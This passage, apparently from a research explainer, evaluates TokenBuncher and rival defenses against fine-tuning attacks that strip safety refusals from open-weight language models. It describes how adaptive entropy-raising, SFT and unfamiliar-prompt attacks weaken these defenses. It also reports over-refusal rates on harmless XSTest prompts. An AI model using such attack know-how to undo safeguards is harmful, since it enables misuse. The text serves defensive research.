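If the algorithm draws new random numbers at each step, they give no token a lasting advantage. Averaged over many draws, the loss is the same as if the other tokens shared λ equally, as in a standard technique called label smoothing. The Token Noiser's main effect may therefore be to flatten the old ranking. In the example above, a perfectly flat ranking would leave the compliant token with almost no probability when the refusal token fell to 50%. Most of the other half would go to tokens that make no sense in that position.

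### Balancing noise against low entropy

Feng and colleagues set λ to 0.01. The following calculation illustrates what that means and is not a result from their paper. In a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, such as Qwen's, each unlikely token would get an average probability of about 7 in 100 million. That sounds negligible, but the entropy of a model that matched the target exactly would be about

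−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln(0.01 / 150,000) ≈ 0.18 nats per token

Random variation among the tokens lowers this figure only slightly. For comparison, a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) began RL training with an entropy of 0.188 and had stopped exploring by the time its entropy reached 0.070. A model that matched the noise target would also produce at least one random token in 63% of 100-token responses. One part of TokenBuncher therefore pushes entropy toward zero while the other pushes it away from zero.

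The conflict is less serious than it looks from the total, because most of the added entropy would be useless to an attacker. Shen argues that in ordinary RL, raising entropy over the whole vocabulary mostly promotes tokens that are useless for the task, so it does little to help the model find better answers. An RL attack needs coherent harmful answers to reward, and random tokens rarely produce them.

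Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the goals are not fully aligned. For the first eighth of training, they use only the entropy reward, to establish the refusals. After that, they alternate between the entropy reward and the Token Noiser at every step. Their 200-step runs therefore have 25 warm-up steps followed by 175 alternating steps, 88 with the entropy reward and 87 with the Token Noiser. They decided against adding the two losses together because that would require careful tuning, and against long separate phases because the model might forget one goal while learning the other.

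The model's refusals remained coherent after this training, but the harmfulness tests sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 95% of the probability. That setting would hide noise at the 1% level, so coherent refusals don't show how closely the model matched the noise target.

### What the Token Noiser adds

Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Token Noiser. They used their standard RL attack and an adaptive attack that tries to undo the defense by also rewarding high entropy.

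| Attack and defense | Harmful Score on HarmBench | Harmful Score on StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy | WMDP-evil accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, without Token Noiser | 1.3% | 2.2% | 89.0% | 46.7% |
| Standard attack, full TokenBuncher | 0.8% | 0.3% | 68.8% | 8.0% |
| Entropy-raising attack, without Token Noiser | 44.8% | 71.9% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| Entropy-raising attack, full TokenBuncher | 0.2% | 1.6% | 58.4% | 6.6% |

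Under the standard attack, the entropy reward alone kept the Harmful Scores near 2% or below. But without the Token Noiser, the model answered almost half of the WMDP-evil questions correctly, even though each one states a malicious purpose. This may be because these multiple-choice questions look quite different from the prompts in the defender's training data, so the refusals the model learned in training may be weaker on them.

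With the Token Noiser, the WMDP-evil score was 8.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model must therefore have been refusing many questions or failing to give usable answers, and the score doesn't show that it had lost the knowledge. After the attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, fell from 56.1% to 45.1%, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 87.6% to 68.8%. Feng and colleagues describe this loss as intentional, since it makes the model less useful to an attacker. But the model could still solve more than two-thirds of the mathematics problems.

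The defense depends heavily on the Token Noiser to resist the entropy-raising attack. Without the Token Noiser, the Harmful Scores rose almost to those of an undefended model, and the model kept its ability in mathematics. An attacker who knows how the defense works could therefore reverse the low entropy with little damage to the model if the Token Noiser were absent. With the Token Noiser in place, the same attack left the Harmful Scores below 2% and cut the mathematics score to 58.4%. Feng and colleagues explain that raising the entropy amplifies the noise and pushes the model toward nonsense.

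However, the model's average Judge Score on HarmBench was 2.45 out of 10 after this attack, compared with 0.59 after the standard one, which suggests that some responses gave the attacker a little help. This attack also raised entropy across the whole vocabulary, which is the case the Token Noiser is best suited to handle.

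## How well does TokenBuncher hold up, and how does it compare with Vaccine, Booster and TAR?

In their own tests, Feng and colleagues found that TokenBuncher kept average Harmful Scores below 1% under RL attacks that broke every other defense they tried. They tested Booster but not Vaccine or TAR. All three were designed to counter SFT attacks and are alignment-stage defenses, meaning the developer builds them into the weights before release.

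### How Vaccine, Booster and TAR work

Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden states, the numbers that its layers pass along as they process text. Vaccine, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, prepares the model for such shifts. At each step of safety training, the algorithm finds the small shift ε that would do the most damage to the model's refusals, and then trains the model to refuse in spite of it:

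min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_safe(θ, ε) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L_safe is the prediction loss on safe answers, and ρ is the largest shift in the hidden states that the defender considers. An attacker who trains for long enough can cause a larger shift.

Booster, from the same group, works with the harmful loss h(θ), which measures how poorly the model predicts harmful answers. An SFT attack succeeds by lowering it. Booster simulates one attack step of size α and adds a penalty for the resulting drop:

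L_safe(θ) + λ [ h(θ) − h(θ − α ∇h(θ) / ‖∇h(θ)‖) ]

Feng and colleagues set λ to 5. At that value, if the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.2, the penalty is 4.0. If it lowers the loss only to 2.9, the penalty is 0.5. Training therefore favors weights from which a single harmful step lowers the loss only slightly, but the penalty doesn't account for the effect of many steps.

TAR (tampering attack resistance), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, simulates longer attacks. The algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several steps, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will be safer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the objective essentially as

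average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ L_retain(θ)

where L_TR measures the harm that remains after the attack and L_retain preserves the model's general ability. Each update needs a new simulated attack, so the cost rises quickly with the length of the attacks.

The choice of L_TR depends on what the defender wants to protect. To preserve refusals, TAR trains the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), TAR can also aim for maximum entropy on hazardous text. The attacked copy's predictions of that text should then be close to random guesses.

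TokenBuncher lowers entropy on harmful requests, but this isn't the opposite of TAR's approach, because the two methods apply entropy to different things. TAR targets how well an attacked model can predict a given hazardous text, while TokenBuncher targets how much the model's own responses vary before an attack. A model could refuse almost every time and still be unable to continue a hazardous text. TokenBuncher's closest equivalent to TAR's target is the Token Noiser, which flattens the probabilities of the alternatives to a refusal.

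### Results against reinforcement learning

Besides Booster, Feng and colleagues tested three defenses against Harmful-RL. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful answers toward random noise, which leaves less for later training to recover. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to print a fixed error token in ordinary conversation, so a real attack would make the model unusable. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, so improving the model on one makes it worse at the other. In the August 2025 preprint, they tested only RepNoise and CTRAP.

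The table gives the mean result for each defense after 12 attacks, which combined three models with four RL algorithms.

| Defense | Harmful Score on HarmBench | Harmful Score on StrongREJECT | WMDP-evil accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 77.9% | 54.0% |
| RepNoise | 48.7% | 74.7% | 49.6% |
| SEAM | 42.0% | 71.2% | 42.8% |
| CTRAP | 37.9% | 72.9% | 41.3% |
| Booster | 39.6% | 65.9% | 29.7% |
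| TokenBuncher | 0.5% | 0.7% | 7.6% |

The paper states that TokenBuncher's Harmful Score averages 0.28% over the two benchmarks, but the individual scores it reports average 0.60%. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, since the highest of the 24 scores was 1.9%. TokenBuncher also protected the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0% and 0.3% after an attack.

The rival defenses looked strong before the attacks; Booster's Harmful Scores, for instance, started at 0.5% or below on all three models. Feng and colleagues found that the rivals' protection disappeared within 50 training steps, while TokenBuncher's scores stayed nearly flat. Booster did retain some effect on WMDP-evil, where its score of 29.7% is not far above chance. Part of that effect may be general damage to the model, because Booster also lowered scores on harmless tests.

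Feng and colleagues argue that the rival defenses failed because they prepare a model for the predictable path of SFT, while RL explores less predictable ones. The comparison can't establish this because it tested the rivals only against RL attacks, and the same models might have failed against a strong SFT attack too. Feng and colleagues gave every rival the same harmful data as TokenBuncher, but they ran the rivals on their default settings without tuning them for these models.

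### Performance on harmless tasks

A defense is of little use to a developer if it makes the model worse for ordinary users. The next table shows results before any attack, averaged over the same three models. XSTest includes harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones, so a low score in the last column means the model refuses too many harmless requests.

| Defense | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
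|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 48.2% | 95.3% |
| RepNoise | 63.3% | 40.9% | 46.4% |
| SEAM | 48.1% | 36.3% | 44.4% |
| CTRAP | 59.5% | 26.2% | 80.4% |
| Booster | 62.3% | 32.5% | 72.7% |
| TokenBuncher | 80.8% | 47.7% | 92.7% |

TokenBuncher barely lowered the model's performance in mathematics and general knowledge, and made it refuse only slightly more harmless prompts. It also reduced compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts from 27% to 4%. On a test of creative thinking, every score stayed within 0.1 points of the original model's.

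The default settings may exaggerate how much the rival defenses damage a model's general knowledge. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned Booster and a version of TAR on three models each in *TamperBench*, and tuning reduced the damage in five of the six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the drop in MMLU-Pro score caused by Booster from 14 points to 8. That is still far more than TokenBuncher's average loss of half a point, though the models differ.

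People who download an open-weight model often want to train it further for harmless purposes. Feng and colleagues trained the defended Qwen2.5-3B on a number puzzle with SFT and on school mathematics with RL, and it learned both about as well as the original model did. They also trained it on human preferences with DPO. When they attacked the three resulting models with RL, no Harmful Score exceeded 0.7%. Harmless fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to remove the defense, at least on a model of this size.

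### Where the protection weakens

Feng and colleagues tried many variations of their attack against the defended Qwen2.5-7B. Longer training, larger groups of rollouts and sampling with more randomness left the Harmful Scores at or below 1.8% on HarmBench and 3.1% on StrongREJECT. The entropy-raising attack also failed as long as the Token Noiser was in place. Two stealthier attacks, one that mixed harmful and harmless training and one that tried to plant a hidden trigger, produced scores below 0.7%.

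The defense was weaker when the attacker used unfamiliar kinds of prompts. It handled slang and misspellings, but prompts that differed more from the defender's raised the Harmful Scores to 13.5% on HarmBench and 14.1% on StrongREJECT, above those of the original, undefended model before any attack (7.8% and 5.8%). The average Judge Score on HarmBench rose to 5.32 out of 10, so more than half of the responses must have given the attacker at least a little help. Feng and colleagues don't report what the same prompts would do to an undefended model, so it is hard to say how much protection remained.

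Adding some of the unfamiliar prompts to the defender's data and training briefly again lowered the scores to 0.5% and 0%. But the defender then knew what kind of prompt to expect, and an attacker who downloads the weights can keep looking for another kind.

TokenBuncher also left the weakly safeguarded reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with Harmful Scores of about 12% on both benchmarks, but an RL attack didn't raise them. The same attack raised the undefended model's scores to 46% and 70%.

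SFT poses a more basic problem, because it doesn't depend on what the model samples. Feng and colleagues gave the defended model varying amounts of harmful SFT before the RL attack. The model recovered some of its harmfulness but got worse at mathematics. When they added part of SEAM to TokenBuncher, this loss was steeper, and the model had lost much of its mathematical ability by the time it became about as harmful as an undefended model after RL.

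It isn't clear how much of that damage comes from the defense, since SFT can also degrade an undefended model, depending on the data and settings. A gentler SFT stage might therefore do less damage than this test suggests. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that current defenses against SFT are imperfect and warn against treating TokenBuncher as a "silver bullet".

Most of these tests also changed only one feature of the attack at a time, but a real attacker could combine changes and keep the best result.

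### An earlier defense against harmful reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues call TokenBuncher "the first general and effective defense against Harmful-RL". Three months before their preprint, *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) presented Reward Neutralization as the first defense framework designed for such attacks, and the TokenBuncher paper doesn't cite it.

Like TokenBuncher, Cao uses RL for the defense and tries to make responses indistinguishable to the attacker's grader. Cao's reward favors the shortest and least informative refusals and penalizes explanations even when the model refuses. If every response is a bare refusal, each one earns the attacker's lowest reward. TokenBuncher rewards predictability directly, without specifying what a refusal should look like, and adds the Token Noiser in case the refusals fail.

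Cao attacked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and rated their responses for harm from 0 to 10:

| Model | Undefended, after the attack | With Reward Neutralization, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.3 | 0.0 |

These results are strong enough to cast doubt on TokenBuncher's claim to be first, unless that claim depends on the word "general". Cao trained a separate defense for each category of harm, covered only biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and tested 20 prompts in each. The attack also used the same scoring criteria as the evaluation. Cao doesn't report how the defense affected general ability. One sample response from a defended model was a meaningless fragment, so some of the low scores may reflect a damaged model instead of a firm refusal. Feng and colleagues tested more RL algorithms, larger sets of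 prompts and a wide range of harmless tasks, so their evidence is much stronger.

### Outside tests of similar defenses

Defenses of this kind have a poor record when other researchers test them. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, with up to 40 configurations of each attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully a response complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that made it most harmful.

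They then built seven defenses into each of three models. Booster barely helped. On two of the models, average scores after malicious attacks were within 0.04 of those for the undefended versions. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers released did better, cutting the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. T-Vaccine, a successor to Vaccine, reduced the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left them highly vulnerable.

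Tuning helped Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, lowering the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of Booster and TAR, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher. Hossain and colleagues named Triplet as a leading defense in their February 2026 abstract, but the version they published at the KDD conference in August concludes that current defenses largely fail.

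*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares Vaccine, Booster and TAR under SFT attacks that update all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one of the tests, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests with ordinary safety training, 57% with Booster, 73% with Vaccine and 91% with TAR. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine combinations of attack data and benchmark. The paper promotes a competing defense, so its authors had less reason to make the other three perform as well as possible.

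In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker keeps training. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates. All 72 attacks made the defended model more harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.37 on average, though the smallest increase was 0.02. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within about 0.01 of the undefended one. One defense, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but that model was less capable from the start.

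Their results also show that a trap meant to destroy a model's abilities may leave most of them intact for the attacker. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while accuracy on general tests fell only from 57% to 50%. TokenBuncher relies on a similar deterrent when its refusals fail. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM are also vulnerable, to different degrees, to simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

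Neither TamperBench nor *A Few Steps Further* covers TokenBuncher or any RL attack, so they don't directly confirm or contradict Feng and colleagues' results. Longer attacks defeated the other defenses, but TokenBuncher's Harmful Scores stayed below 2% when Feng and colleagues extended the RL attack to five times its usual length. However, extra time is less useful to an RL attacker whose rollouts all earn the same reward than to an SFT attacker who supplies the answers. Both outside studies mainly used SFT attacks, which TokenBuncher's entropy reward was never meant to stop.
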